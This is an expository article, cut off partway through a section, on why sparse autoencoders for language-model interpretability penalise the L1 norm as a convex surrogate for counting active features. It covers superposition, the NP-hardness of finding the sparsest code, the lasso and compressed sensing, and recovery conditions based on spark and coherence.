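# The L1 norm as a convex surrogate for counting active features in sparse autoencoders

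## What it means to count active features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few recurring parts, called features, which researchers hope people can understand one at a time. The number of active features is the snapshot's L0. Ordinary training methods cannot minimise L0 directly, so the original sparse autoencoders penalised the L1 norm, which adds up how strongly the features are active. Researchers in statistics and signal processing had used the same substitute for decades.

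### Features as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces a list of d numbers, the activation vector x. Most positions in this list (neurons) don't track a single recognisable property of the text. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

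The usual explanation, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), is that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network encodes, has its own direction in the d-dimensional space. These directions need not line up with single neurons. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), the vector at the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

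A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually orthogonal directions, but a language model seems to represent far more than d features. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks do this through superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that, for any fixed tolerance, the number of directions that are orthogonal to within that tolerance grows exponentially with d. Because the directions are not exactly orthogonal, features that are active together interfere with one another. In Levine's example of five directions in a plane, 72° apart, if two neighbours are both active at strength 1, projecting the vector onto the first gives 1 + cos 72°, about 1.31, instead of 1. Such errors are tolerable while few features are active at once.

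Elhage and colleagues observed this in toy networks that had only two dimensions for five features. When the features were active most of the time, training kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise to real networks, where some representations do not fit the picture of one direction per feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of days of the week and months, which language models appear to arrange in circles.

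### Three directions in a plane

Suppose for now that we know the directions. We can write them as the N columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, and the strengths as a list h of N numbers, the code. Then x = Dh. Under superposition, N is larger than d, so this system has more unknowns than equations.

The smallest case worth drawing has two dimensions and three directions, 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

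These three columns add up to zero, so adding the same number t to every entry of a code leaves the activation vector unchanged. The codes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both produce x = (2, 0), as does (2 + t, t, t) for any t. In general, if some code produces an activation vector, the codes that produce it form a space of at least N − d dimensions, where N is the number of columns and d is the number of entries in the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary has 4,096 columns for a layer of 512 neurons, so this space has at least 3,584 dimensions.

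Of the solutions (2 + t, t, t), only t = 0 explains x with one active feature, giving (2, 0, 0). Setting t = −2 gives (0, −2, −2), which has two active features, and every other value of t gives three. Requiring the fewest active features therefore selects (2, 0, 0).

The sparsest code is not always the true one. The code (1, 1, 0) produces d₁ + d₂, which equals −d₃, so (0, 0, −1) produces the same vector with one fewer active feature. Standard sparse autoencoders don't allow negative feature values, which rules out (0, 0, −1) and makes (1, 1, 0) the sparsest code again. But restricting signs does not help with (1, 1, 1), which produces the zero vector, as (0, 0, 0) does. Shi and colleagues use this pair to show that there are codes no method can recover. The sparsest code is the right one only if the true code is sparse enough for the dictionary.

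### Measuring sparsity with L0 and L1

The support of a code h is the set of positions where it is non-zero. L0, written ‖h‖₀, is the size of the support. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) calls a vector k-sparse if its support has at most k members. L1, written ‖h‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For a code without negative entries, this is the sum of the entries.

| Code | Support | L0 | L1 |
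|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | {1} | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | {1, 2} | 2 | 2 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 2) | {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 2.02 |
| (3, 1, 1) | {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 5 |

The codes (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have the same L1, though the second uses twice as many features. The code (0.01, 0.01, 2) has only a slightly higher L1 but the highest possible L0, because L0 counts every nonzero activation equally, however small. Doubling a code doubles its L1 but doesn't change its L0, so L0 is not strictly a norm, although people often call it one.

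In the plane, the L1 norm and the number of active features happen to be smallest at the same code for x = (2, 0), which is (2, 0, 0). The L1 norm of the code (2 + t, t, t) is 2 + 3t when t is positive and 2 + |t| when t is between −2 and 0, and it keeps growing as t falls below −2.

Papers on sparse autoencoders also use "L0" for the number of active features averaged over many tokens, so an autoencoder can have an L0 of 1.8 even though the count for any single code is a whole number.

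### The standard sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the directions in a real network. A sparse autoencoder has to learn them, together with a rule for computing codes. The standard version, from Bricken and colleagues, has two parts:

- encoder: h = ReLU(W(x − b_d) + b_e)
- decoder: x̂ = Dh + b_d

The encoder subtracts a fixed bias b_d from the activation vector, multiplies the result by an N × d matrix W, adds a bias b_e, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A latent is therefore exactly zero, or off, when its total before the ReLU is negative. The decoder sums the columns of D, weighted by the code h, and adds b_d back to give the reconstruction x̂. Apart from this offset, the reconstruction is the familiar x ≈ Dh.

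Each of the N learned units has a row of W, an entry of b_e and a column of D. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, among others, call these units latents and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the units may or may not have captured. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 8 billion activation vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) developed much the same design in parallel, but used the transpose of the decoder matrix as the encoder matrix.

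Training adjusts W, D and the biases to minimise the average, over the data, of

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term of the loss is half the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of the code multiplied by λ, which sets how heavily activation is penalized relative to reconstruction error. When λ is zero, the loss doesn't penalize using every latent at once, but when λ is very large, an all-zero code minimizes the loss and the autoencoder outputs b_d for every input. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), intermediate values of λ usually give the most interpretable results.

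Papers scale the terms differently, so their coefficients are not directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the ½, so λ is half their coefficient. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the d entries of the vector, so λ is d/2 times their coefficient, or 256 times for a layer of 512 neurons.

Every column of D must also have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty just by rescaling the weights. Halving a latent's row of W and its entry of b_e while doubling its column of D leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the latent's contribution to L1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that repeating this drives the penalty towards zero without switching off any latents. A later variant lets the lengths vary and multiplies each activation by the length of its column. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*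 (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this variant has the same optimal solutions up to scaling.

Newer designs change the activation function or the penalty, but the version with a ReLU activation and an L1 penalty remains the reference point. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for example, introduces it as the standard sparse autoencoder.

### Why researchers want a low count

A small number of active latents is useful partly because a person has to look at every one of them to understand what a layer is doing at one token, which is manageable for a dozen latents but not for several thousand. It also helps if each latent is active rarely and for a recognisable reason. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active.

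The other reason is that superposition only works well when few features are active at once. If a layer uses superposition, the real code behind each activation vector should be sparse, and a dense code is probably wrong.

That argument supports matching the true count but gives no reason to go below it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic data made from five features, with an average of two active at a time and one feature correlated with the other four. An autoencoder that was allowed an average of two active latents recovered all five features. When they started another at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8, training moved it to latents that mixed the correlated features together. In a larger test, with 50 features and a true average of 11, an autoencoder held to an L0 of 5 learned the wrong directions and reached a mean squared error of 2.73, while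 the correct directions gave 4.88 under the same limit. So when the permitted count is too low, minimising reconstruction error leads to the wrong dictionary. The true count for a language model is unknown, which makes this problem harder to avoid in practice.

### Why gradient descent cannot use the count

Gradient descent has trouble minimizing ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₀, the obvious loss for researchers who care about L0. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step downhill, so it can only respond to how tiny changes in the weights affect the loss.

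Let z be a latent's value before the ReLU. The latent contributes 0 to L0 when z is negative and 1 when z is positive, regardless of the size of z. A small enough change in z on either side of zero leaves the count unchanged, so the slope is zero there. At z = 0 the contribution jumps, and the slope is undefined. The gradient of the whole loss is therefore just the gradient of the reconstruction term, and training proceeds as if λ were zero.

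In the code (0.01, 0.01, 2), setting the two small entries to zero would cut L0 from 3 to 1 and barely change the reconstruction. But a small step that lowers one of them from 0.01 to 0.009 leaves L0 at 3, so the slope of L0 is zero there, even though the count would drop if the entry reached zero. L1 has a slope of 1 for every positive activation, so the penalty pushes the small entries down with the same force λ until they reach zero. It pushes equally hard on the entry of 2, which should stay where it is. This causes shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of active features.

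Rajamanoharan and colleagues later trained on L0 itself by estimating the gradient of its average over many inputs. This average is smooth, although the count for a single input is not. The other approach is to search through the possible sets of active features without using gradients, but an exact search is NP-hard.

### Two unknowns, the code and the dictionary

Finding the code when the dictionary is given, as in the example in the plane, is called sparse coding. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) states the problem for one activation vector x and a fixed dictionary D: find the code h with at most k non-zero entries that brings Dh closest to x. When D is also unknown, the problem becomes dictionary learning, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as conceptually harder still.

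A single vector is not enough to judge a dictionary, but sparsity over many vectors helps to choose one. Suppose the data lie in a plane, with two features that point along the axes and are never active together. A dictionary with the axes as its columns gives every vector a code with one non-zero entry. Rotating both columns by 45° still allows perfect reconstruction if codes may have negative entries, so reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish the two dictionaries. However, a vector of length 1 along either axis now needs two entries of magnitude 0.71, which raises its L0 from 1 to 2 and its L1 from 1 to 1.41.

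A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary and the codes together. Dorrell's ideal problem is to minimise the loss over the dictionary and over every code separately, with non-negative codes and unit-length dictionary columns. The standard autoencoder also requires each code to be the output of one linear map followed by a ReLU, so it may miss the best code even for its own dictionary.

Even a correct dictionary does not always determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data with the same accuracy but activates different latents on some inputs.

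## Why the L1 norm replaced the count

### The search for the sparsest code

Knowing the correct dictionary D still leaves the problem of finding the sparsest code for each activation vector. The direct way is to try every support, or set of latents that could be active. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 active latents out of 2,048, and each choice requires solving a small least-squares problem to find the best activations. At a billion supports per second, the search would take about 2 × 10³¹ years for a single activation vector.

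A cleverer algorithm could skip most of the list, but probably not enough of it in the worst case. Natarajan proved in 1995 that the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it in time growing only as a power of the problem's size would also lead to fast algorithms for many well-known problems that have no known fast algorithm, such as the travelling salesman problem. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

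The proof turns a puzzle about sets into a question about sparse codes. The puzzle starts with m objects and a list of triplets of those objects, and asks whether some of the triplets together contain every object exactly once. To translate it, give D one column per triplet, with a 1 in the positions of its three objects and a 0 elsewhere, and let x be the vector of m ones. With six objects and the triplets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the columns are

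d₁ = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)

and the code (1, 0, 1) produces x. Each column fills three positions, so filling all m takes at least m/3 columns, and m/3 are enough only if no two of them overlap. The vector x therefore has a code with m/3 active latents exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Scaling the columns to length 1 multiplies the activations by √3 and leaves the count alone.) The puzzle belongs to the same family of hard problems, so finding the sparsest code must be at least as hard.

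Forbidding negative activations doesn't make the problem easier, because the code that solves the puzzle contains only zeros and ones. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues use this in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* to extend the result to non-negative codes, such as those a ReLU produces. They also repair the proof for the penalised version of the problem, which adds a fixed penalty per active latent to the squared error. An earlier proof rescaled with the exponent 1/p, which is undefined at p = 0, the case that counts active latents. Their proof works for penalties below 3, or below 1.5 when the squared error carries a factor of ½. They leave larger penalties open, but the same argument works for any penalty if x is scaled up enough, since multiplying x by c multiplies the squared errors in the construction by c².

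Finding a nearly minimal count is also hard in general. Nguyen and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a count within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of columns.

All of these results concern the worst case, and some dictionaries are easier. If the columns of D are orthogonal, the best code with k active latents keeps the k largest inner products between x and the columns. An overcomplete dictionary cannot have orthogonal columns, but they may be close enough to orthogonal for a fast method to succeed. Researchers developed two families of such methods. Greedy methods add one latent at a time, usually the one that most reduces the remaining error. Relaxation methods replace the count with a function that is easier to minimise, usually the L1 norm.

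### The closest convex function to the count

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. If some other point were lower than a local minimum, the line from the minimum to that point would slope downwards from the start. The graph lies on or below the line, so it would have to go down too, and the first point would not be a local minimum. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill therefore cannot get stuck at a point worse than the best one.

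The count is not convex. For a single activation h, it is 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = 1. At h = ½ the count is 1, which is above the line between those points, where the height is ½. L1 is convex, but so are many other functions, including the sum of squares. The usual argument for choosing L1 is that, for activations between −1 and 1, it is the convex envelope of the count, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds it.

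That is true only if the activations have a limit. Suppose that no activation is larger than M in absolute value. For a single activation the envelope is then |h|/M, and the proof is short:

1. |h|/M is convex. It never exceeds the count, because it is 0 at zero and at most 1 everywhere else in the range.
2. Let f be any other convex function that never exceeds the count. Then f(0) ≤ 0 and f(M) ≤ 1.
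3. Any h between 0 and M is a weighted average of the two endpoints, with weight h/M on M and 1 − h/M on 0. Since f is convex, f(h) ≤ (h/M) f(M) + (1 − h/M) f(0) ≤ h/M.
4. The same steps with −M in place of M cover negative h. So f never exceeds |h|/M.

For a code h with N entries, each at most M in absolute value, the convex envelope of the count is ‖h‖₁/M. Any non-negative code within this limit is a weighted average of codes whose entries are all either 0 or M, and for those codes the count equals ‖h‖₁/M exactly. A convex function that never exceeds the count is therefore at most ‖h‖₁/M at those codes, and by convexity at their weighted averages too. The same argument applies to other patterns of signs. Jojic, Saria and Koller, in *Convex envelopes of complexity controlling penalties*, derive the same result for M = 1 by taking the convex conjugate twice.

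Without a limit on the size of the activations, the convex envelope of the count is zero. Once a convex function starts to rise, it keeps rising at least as steeply, so it eventually passes 1, the most that a single activation can add to the count. The only convex functions that never exceed the count are therefore constants, and the largest of these is 0. The common statement that L1 is the convex envelope of L0 omits a necessary condition, that the activations are bounded.

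Jojic and colleagues point out that changing M, the upper bound on activations, has the same effect as rescaling λ. If each active latent should add 1 to the penalty and no activation exceeds 20, then λ = 1/20 = 0.05 per unit of activation. An activation of 20 adds the intended 1, but an activation of 0.5 adds only 0.025, so a hundred latents active at 0.5 add 2.5 in total instead of 100.

One value of M cannot suit activations of very different sizes. If one latent reaches 20 while another never exceeds 0.5, the tightest convex function would penalize the first at 0.05 per unit and the second at 2 per unit, but the standard loss penalizes both at the same rate. Giving each latent its own rate would only partly help, because the penalty would equal the count of one only at that latent's strongest activation and would be too low for weaker ones. A sparse autoencoder also has no natural M.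 The sizes of its activations depend on the scale of its input vectors, and researchers choose λ by trying several values.

A more basic objection, from Jojic and colleagues, is that the argument takes the convex envelope of the penalty alone, when the quantity to minimise is the penalty plus an error. The envelope of the whole sum would be tighter, and its minimum would equal that of the original problem. But for squared error plus a count, computing that envelope is as hard as solving the original problem.

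Replacing only the count with the L1 norm can approximate a penalty less closely than taking the convex envelope of the whole penalty. If each non-zero entry between −1 and 1 has a penalty of 0.2 plus half its square, an entry of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.245. Replacing only the count gives 0.105, while the envelope gives 0.19. For entries with absolute value above about 0.63, the envelope equals the original penalty, but replacing only the count still gives too low a value unless the absolute value is 1.

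In another of their examples, an L1 penalty has no effect. If the entries of a vector are non-negative and must add up to 1, as the probabilities of a set of outcomes do, its L1 norm is always 1. The penalty therefore adds the same constant to every candidate and cannot favour a sparse one. Sparse autoencoders avoid this particular failure because ReLU codes have no fixed total, but the example shows that minimizing the closest convex function to the count doesn't guarantee a sparse solution.

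### Why L1 produces exact zeros

In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, (2, 0, 0) minimizes both L0 and L1 among the codes (2 + t, t, t). If negative entries are allowed, the sum of squares, (2 + t)² + 2t², is smallest at t = −⅔, where all three entries are nonzero.

| Code | Active entries | L1 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) | 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
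| (0, −2, −2) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Squaring makes one large entry expensive and several medium ones cheap, so the minimum spreads the activation over all three latents.

Geometrically, the codes with an L1 norm of at most r form the L1 ball, which is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three, with its corners on the axes. As r grows from 0, the ball first touches the line of codes that produce x at the code with the smallest L1 norm. Here that happens at r = 2, at the corner (2, 0, 0). The corresponding ball for the sum of squares is a sphere. It has no corners, and it first touches the line at the point nearest the origin, which need not lie on an axis.

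The L1 ball has two corners for each latent, and each corner is a code with only that latent active. Codes with two active latents lie on the edges, those with three on the triangular faces, and so on. As the ball grows, it tends to first touch a flat set at a corner, an edge or another low-dimensional face.

This tendency comes with only a weak guarantee. Among the codes that minimise L1 for a given x, at least one has at most d active latents. If more than d are active, their columns are linearly dependent, since the space has only d dimensions, so the activations can be shifted in some combination without changing Dh. L1 changes at a constant rate during the shift until an activation reaches zero. Shifting to that point in a direction in which L1 doesn't rise switches off one latent, and repeating the step brings the number down to d. For Bricken and colleagues' layer of 512 neurons, this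 would guarantee at most 512 active latents out of 4,096. The corners alone therefore rule out fully dense codes, but whether as few as a dozen latents are active depends on the dictionary and on how sparse the true code is.

The slope of a squared penalty shrinks to zero as the activation does, so a latent that improves the reconstruction even slightly stays on. The slope of the L1 penalty stays at λ all the way down, so a latent goes to zero whenever a small activation would improve the reconstruction by less than λ per unit. Suppose the best unpenalised activation for a lone latent is 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the L1 penalty sets it to exactly 0, while a squared penalty of (λ/2)h² only lowers it to about 0.0091.

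The sum of |h|ᵖ has sharp corners on the axes only when p is 1 or less, and it is convex only when p is 1 or more, so the L1 norm (p = 1) is the only choice with both properties.

### L1 as a linear programme

Minimising L1 subject to exact reconstruction has another practical advantage, which is that it is a linear programme: a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Absolute values are not linear, but there is a standard way round this. Write each entry of the code as the difference of two non-negative numbers, h = u − v, and solve

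minimise Σ(uᵢ + vᵢ) subject to D(u − v) = x, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0.

At the minimum, uᵢ and vᵢ are never both positive, because lowering both by the same amount would keep h unchanged and reduce the objective, so the sum of all the uᵢ and vᵢ equals ‖h‖₁. Economists and engineers had been solving linear programmes by computer since the early 1950s, so anyone who could state a sparse coding problem in this form could use existing software. If the reconstruction can have some error, minimising ½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁ is a quadratic programme, which is also convex and has efficient solvers.

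The splitting is unnecessary for non-negative codes, because the L1 norm is already linear on them. It has no kink at zero there, so activations reach exactly zero because the penalty pushes them down and they cannot go negative.

In the plane, non-negativity allows only the codes with t ≥ 0, and (2, 0, 0) is at the boundary t = 0. Under this constraint, even minimizing the sum of squares selects (2, 0, 0), because the unconstrained minimizer has negative entries. So a squared penalty can leave a latent in a ReLU code at exactly zero if the reconstruction error would push it below zero, despite the usual claim that squared penalties give no exact zeros. L1 also sets some latents to zero that would slightly improve the reconstruction.

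A ReLU also makes it easier for training to set activations to exactly zero. Suppose a signed activation is 0.013 and each gradient step on an L1 penalty moves it 0.005 towards zero. It goes to 0.008, then 0.003, then −0.002, and then keeps alternating between the last two values without reaching zero. With a ReLU, training only has to push the latent's input below zero, because any negative input gives an activation of exactly zero.

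### From seismic data to sparse codes

The tendency of L1 minimisation to produce exact zeros first proved useful when applied to a model's errors. Geophysicists in the early 1970s had to fit models to data full of gross errors, such as noise bursts and dead recording channels. Claerbout and Muir (1973), in *Robust Modeling with Erratic Data*, start with an experiment that gives 2.17, 2.14 and 1638.03 on three successive days. Minimising the sum of squared errors gives the mean, about 547.45, whereas minimising the sum of absolute errors gives the median, 2.17.

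Claerbout and Muir then extend the idea from a single average to systems with more equations than unknowns. Minimising the sum of absolute errors usually satisfies as many equations exactly as there are unknowns and leaves all the error in the rest. For example, a line fitted to three points in this way passes through two of them, and all the error is at the third. The list of errors is sparse in the same sense that a code is. They quote Gauss, who described this property in 1809 when discussing a method of Boscovich and Laplace.

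Their framework also covers the non-negative case. They let the penalty have different slopes for positive and negative errors, and treat an inequality constraint as the special case where one slope is extremely steep. The penalty on a ReLU code has this shape, with slope λ above zero and an infinite value below zero.

To get sparse codes, researchers had to move the L1 norm from the errors to the coefficients. Santosa and Symes did this in 1986 for seismic recordings. Echoes come mainly from the boundaries between layers of rock, so a good explanation of a recording should contain a few sharp reflections and nothing in between. The instruments record only a band of frequencies, so many patterns of reflections fit the same recording. An L1 penalty favours those with few reflections.

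Writing for the Stanford Exploration Project, a geophysics research group, Guitton explains the difference in terms of probability. A squared penalty corresponds to assuming that the coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution, which spreads the energy of a signal over many coefficients. An L1 penalty corresponds to assuming an exponential distribution, which concentrates the energy in a few peaks. If the errors are Gaussian with variance σ² and the coefficients are exponential with average size b, then the most probable code minimises ½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁ with λ = σ²/b. However, a number drawn from an exponential distribution is practically never exactly zero, so codes that followed the assumed distribution would not be sparse. The zeros appear only because the method selects the single most probable code.

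Statisticians arrived at the same formula from regression. In 1996 Tibshirani proposed the lasso, which fits a linear model by least squares while limiting the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. A typical use is predicting the blood pressure of a hundred patients from measurements of two thousand genes. Ordinary least squares has infinitely many solutions that fit these data perfectly, and almost all of them use every gene. The lasso gives a solution that uses only some of them. Limiting the sum is equivalent to adding λ times the sum to the error, because every solution of one problem is a solution of the other for a suitable limit or λ.

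Each part of the lasso has a counterpart in the sparse autoencoder:

| Lasso | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Response: one number per patient | Activation vector x: one number per neuron |
| Design matrix: one column per gene | Dictionary D: one column per latent |
| Coefficients | Code h |
| Genes with non-zero coefficients | Support |
| One regression | One activation vector |

For a fixed dictionary, the sparse autoencoder's objective matches the lasso exactly, except that feature activations cannot be negative. A statistician using the lasso has measured the design matrix and knows what each column means, whereas the columns of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are unknown and shared by billions of regressions.

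The idea of learning the columns of D from data came from neuroscience. Also in 1996, Olshausen and Field trained a model to describe small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few learned patterns. The patterns were short, oriented edges, much like those that cells in the first stage of the visual cortex respond to. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including the absolute value. Their model learned D, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it ran a separate optimisation to find the code for each patch.

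In signal processing, Chen, Donoho and Saunders published basis pursuit in 1998. Given more waveforms than a signal needs, it uses a linear programme to find the combination that reproduces the signal exactly with the smallest L1 norm. In 2006, Candès, Romberg and Tao, and separately Donoho, founded compressed sensing on proofs that, under suitable conditions, the code with the smallest L1 norm is also the sparsest. By then, researchers recognised the separate lines of work as one tradition. *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (2007), by Candès, Wakin and Boyd, cites Claerbout and Muir, Santosa and Symes, the lasso and basis pursuit.

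Compressed sensing also changed the role of the matrix, because an engineer who builds a scanner or sensor can often choose measurements for which the theorems hold. Training has already fixed the feature directions in a language model, so someone who studies the model cannot choose them.

### How L1 reached language models

The superposition hypothesis made compressed sensing relevant to interpretability research. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents more sparse features than it has dimensions. Recovering those features from the layer's activations would then be a compressed sensing problem, except that the matrix mapping features to activations is unknown.

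In 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at the AI company Conjecture, trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on synthetic data and on a small language model. They chose this design because it was among the simplest and most scalable forms of sparse coding. They were unsure it would recover the directions that generated the synthetic data, and were slightly surprised when it did. They cited a proof about L1 minimisation in a textbook by Wright and Ma as theoretical support.

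That proof assumes that the dictionary matrix D is known and that its columns are sufficiently close to orthogonal. It shows that if x = Dh and h is sparse enough, then h has a smaller L1 norm than any other code that produces x. The proof doesn't cover how to find D. It also applies to the exact minimiser of the L1 norm, whereas an autoencoder computes its code with one linear map and a ReLU. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used the same penalty and also expected recovery, but relied on their experiment to justify going from a known dictionary to a learned one.

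That step also gives up convexity, the original reason for choosing L1. The loss is convex in h when D is fixed, but not when both can change. Suppose one autoencoder has learned two features perfectly, and a second is identical except that the two latents are swapped. Both have the same loss, so if the loss were convex, the autoencoder halfway between them would do at least as well. But its two latents both have the average of the original directions, so it can't represent the features separately, and its loss is higher. The swap itself is harmless because the order of the latents doesn't matter, but it proves that the loss isn't convex. Convexity therefore no longer guarantees that training won't stop at a local minimum that isn't global.

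L1 keeps the more modest advantage that gradient descent can use its slope, which costs almost nothing to compute.

Cunningham and colleagues built directly on this work in 2023. They justify the penalty in one sentence, saying that recovery of the ground-truth features can be shown both empirically, citing Sharkey and colleagues, and theoretically, citing Wright and Ma. This makes the theorem appear to cover more than it does, because it supports the recovery of codes, but their autoencoder also had to recover the dictionary. They also assumed that a real language model's activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, which had been true of the synthetic vectors by construction.

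One experiment tested whether the penalty made a difference in practice. A language model completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the earlier text determined the right name. The researchers replaced the activations of some latents with those from a sentence with a different name, and measured how many replacements it took to bring the model's predictions close to those for the other sentence. Latents trained with an L1 penalty needed fewer replacements than the directions found by principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't look for sparsity. Latents trained without the penalty (λ = 0) did not have this advantage. The result supports having a sparsity penalty, but it doesn't show that L1 is better than another penalty or a direct limit on the count, because the experiment didn't test those alternatives.

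Bricken and colleagues describe finding the code as a compressed sensing problem, note that its exact form is NP-hard, and argue that only sparsity makes it possible to recover a long code from a shorter activation vector. They tried several classic dictionary learning methods before choosing a sparse autoencoder, for two reasons. First, a sparse autoencoder can process billions of activation vectors, and they believed they needed a very large and varied set to find the features of a model trained on a broad range of text. Second, they worried that stronger methods might recover features that the language model itself cannot use.

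Both are reasons for using an autoencoder instead of solving a separate problem for each activation vector, and neither is a reason to prefer L1 to other penalties. Bricken and colleagues say only that the L1 term encourages sparsity, without appealing to a recovery theorem. They also assume that the features are sparse. They call the known examples of features in language models suggestive, and admit that understanding of them is limited. Their proposed improvements for future work include penalties beyond a simple L1 term.

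## When minimising L1 finds the sparsest code

The proof that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge cited belongs to a family of theorems that give conditions under which minimising the L1 norm recovers the true code. These theorems assume a known dictionary D, whose columns have length 1, and a solver that finds the exact L1 minimum for each activation vector x. They also assume that x = Dh₀ exactly, where the true code h₀ has k non-zero entries.

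Most recovery guarantees for L1 minimisation allow entries of either sign, but they also apply to the non-negative codes that a ReLU produces. If h₀ is non-negative and has the smallest L1 norm of all the codes that produce x, it also has the smallest among the non-negative ones. Forbidding negative activations rules out alternative codes, so it can only make recovery easier.

### When only one sparse code fits

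Even a perfect search for the sparsest code cannot identify h₀ if another code with the same number of active latents produces the same vector. Whether this can happen depends on the spark of D, which is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. For the three directions in a plane, the spark is 3, because no two are parallel but all three add up to zero.

If two different codes h and g both produce x, then D(h − g) = 0, so h − g has at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. It cannot have more non-zero entries than h and g have in total. If one code has fewer active latents than half the spark, any other code for x must therefore have more than half, so the first code is the unique sparsest one. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) also gives the converse, so every x has at most one code with k or fewer active latents if and only if the spark is greater than 2k. In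 the plane this allows only k = 1. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1), which produce the same vector, have three active latents in total.

The spark is at most d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. Columns with independent Gaussian entries reach this maximum with probability 1, so for a random dictionary with d = 512, any code with up to 256 active latents is the sparsest one for its input. Two identical columns reduce the spark to 2, and then even a single active latent may be ambiguous. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) points out that computing the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

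### Coherence

The coherence μ is much easier to compute, because it involves only pairs of columns. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns:

μ = max |dᵢᵀdⱼ| over all i ≠ j

A dictionary with 2,048 columns has about 2.1 million pairs, which a computer can check in moments. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then h₀ is both the unique sparsest code and the unique code with the smallest L1 norm. Gribonval and Nielsen did related work the same year in *Sparse representations in unions of bases*, which extended earlier results about pairs of orthonormal bases to more general dictionaries.

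The proof is short. Let e be the difference between h₀ and some other code that produces x, so that De = 0.

1. Taking the inner product of De = 0 with column dᵢ gives eᵢ = −Σ eⱼdᵢᵀdⱼ, where the sum runs over all j ≠ i.
2. None of those inner products exceeds μ in absolute value, so |eᵢ| ≤ μ(‖e‖₁ − |eᵢ|), which rearranges to |eᵢ| ≤ ‖e‖₁ · μ/(1 + μ).
3. Any k entries of e therefore contain at most a fraction kμ/(1 + μ) of its L1 norm. This is less than half when k < ½(1 + 1/μ).
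4. Moving from h₀ to h₀ + e can lower the L1 norm on the support of h₀ by at most the sum of |eᵢ| there. Off the support, it raises the norm by the sum of |eᵢ| there, which is larger. So every other code has a larger L1 norm than h₀.

The directions in the plane have μ = ½, so the bound is 1.5 and the theorem covers k = 1, as the spark condition does.

The theorem is also useful when k is unknown. *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ1/ℓ0-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019) notes that if L1 minimisation returns a code with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active latents, that code must be the sparsest.

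### The null space property

Step 4 of the proof doesn't use coherence. It needs only that the k entries on the support contain less than half of the L1 norm of e. The null space property of order k states this as a condition on D: for every non-zero e with De = 0, and every set S of k positions,

Σ |eᵢ| over S < Σ |eᵢ| outside S

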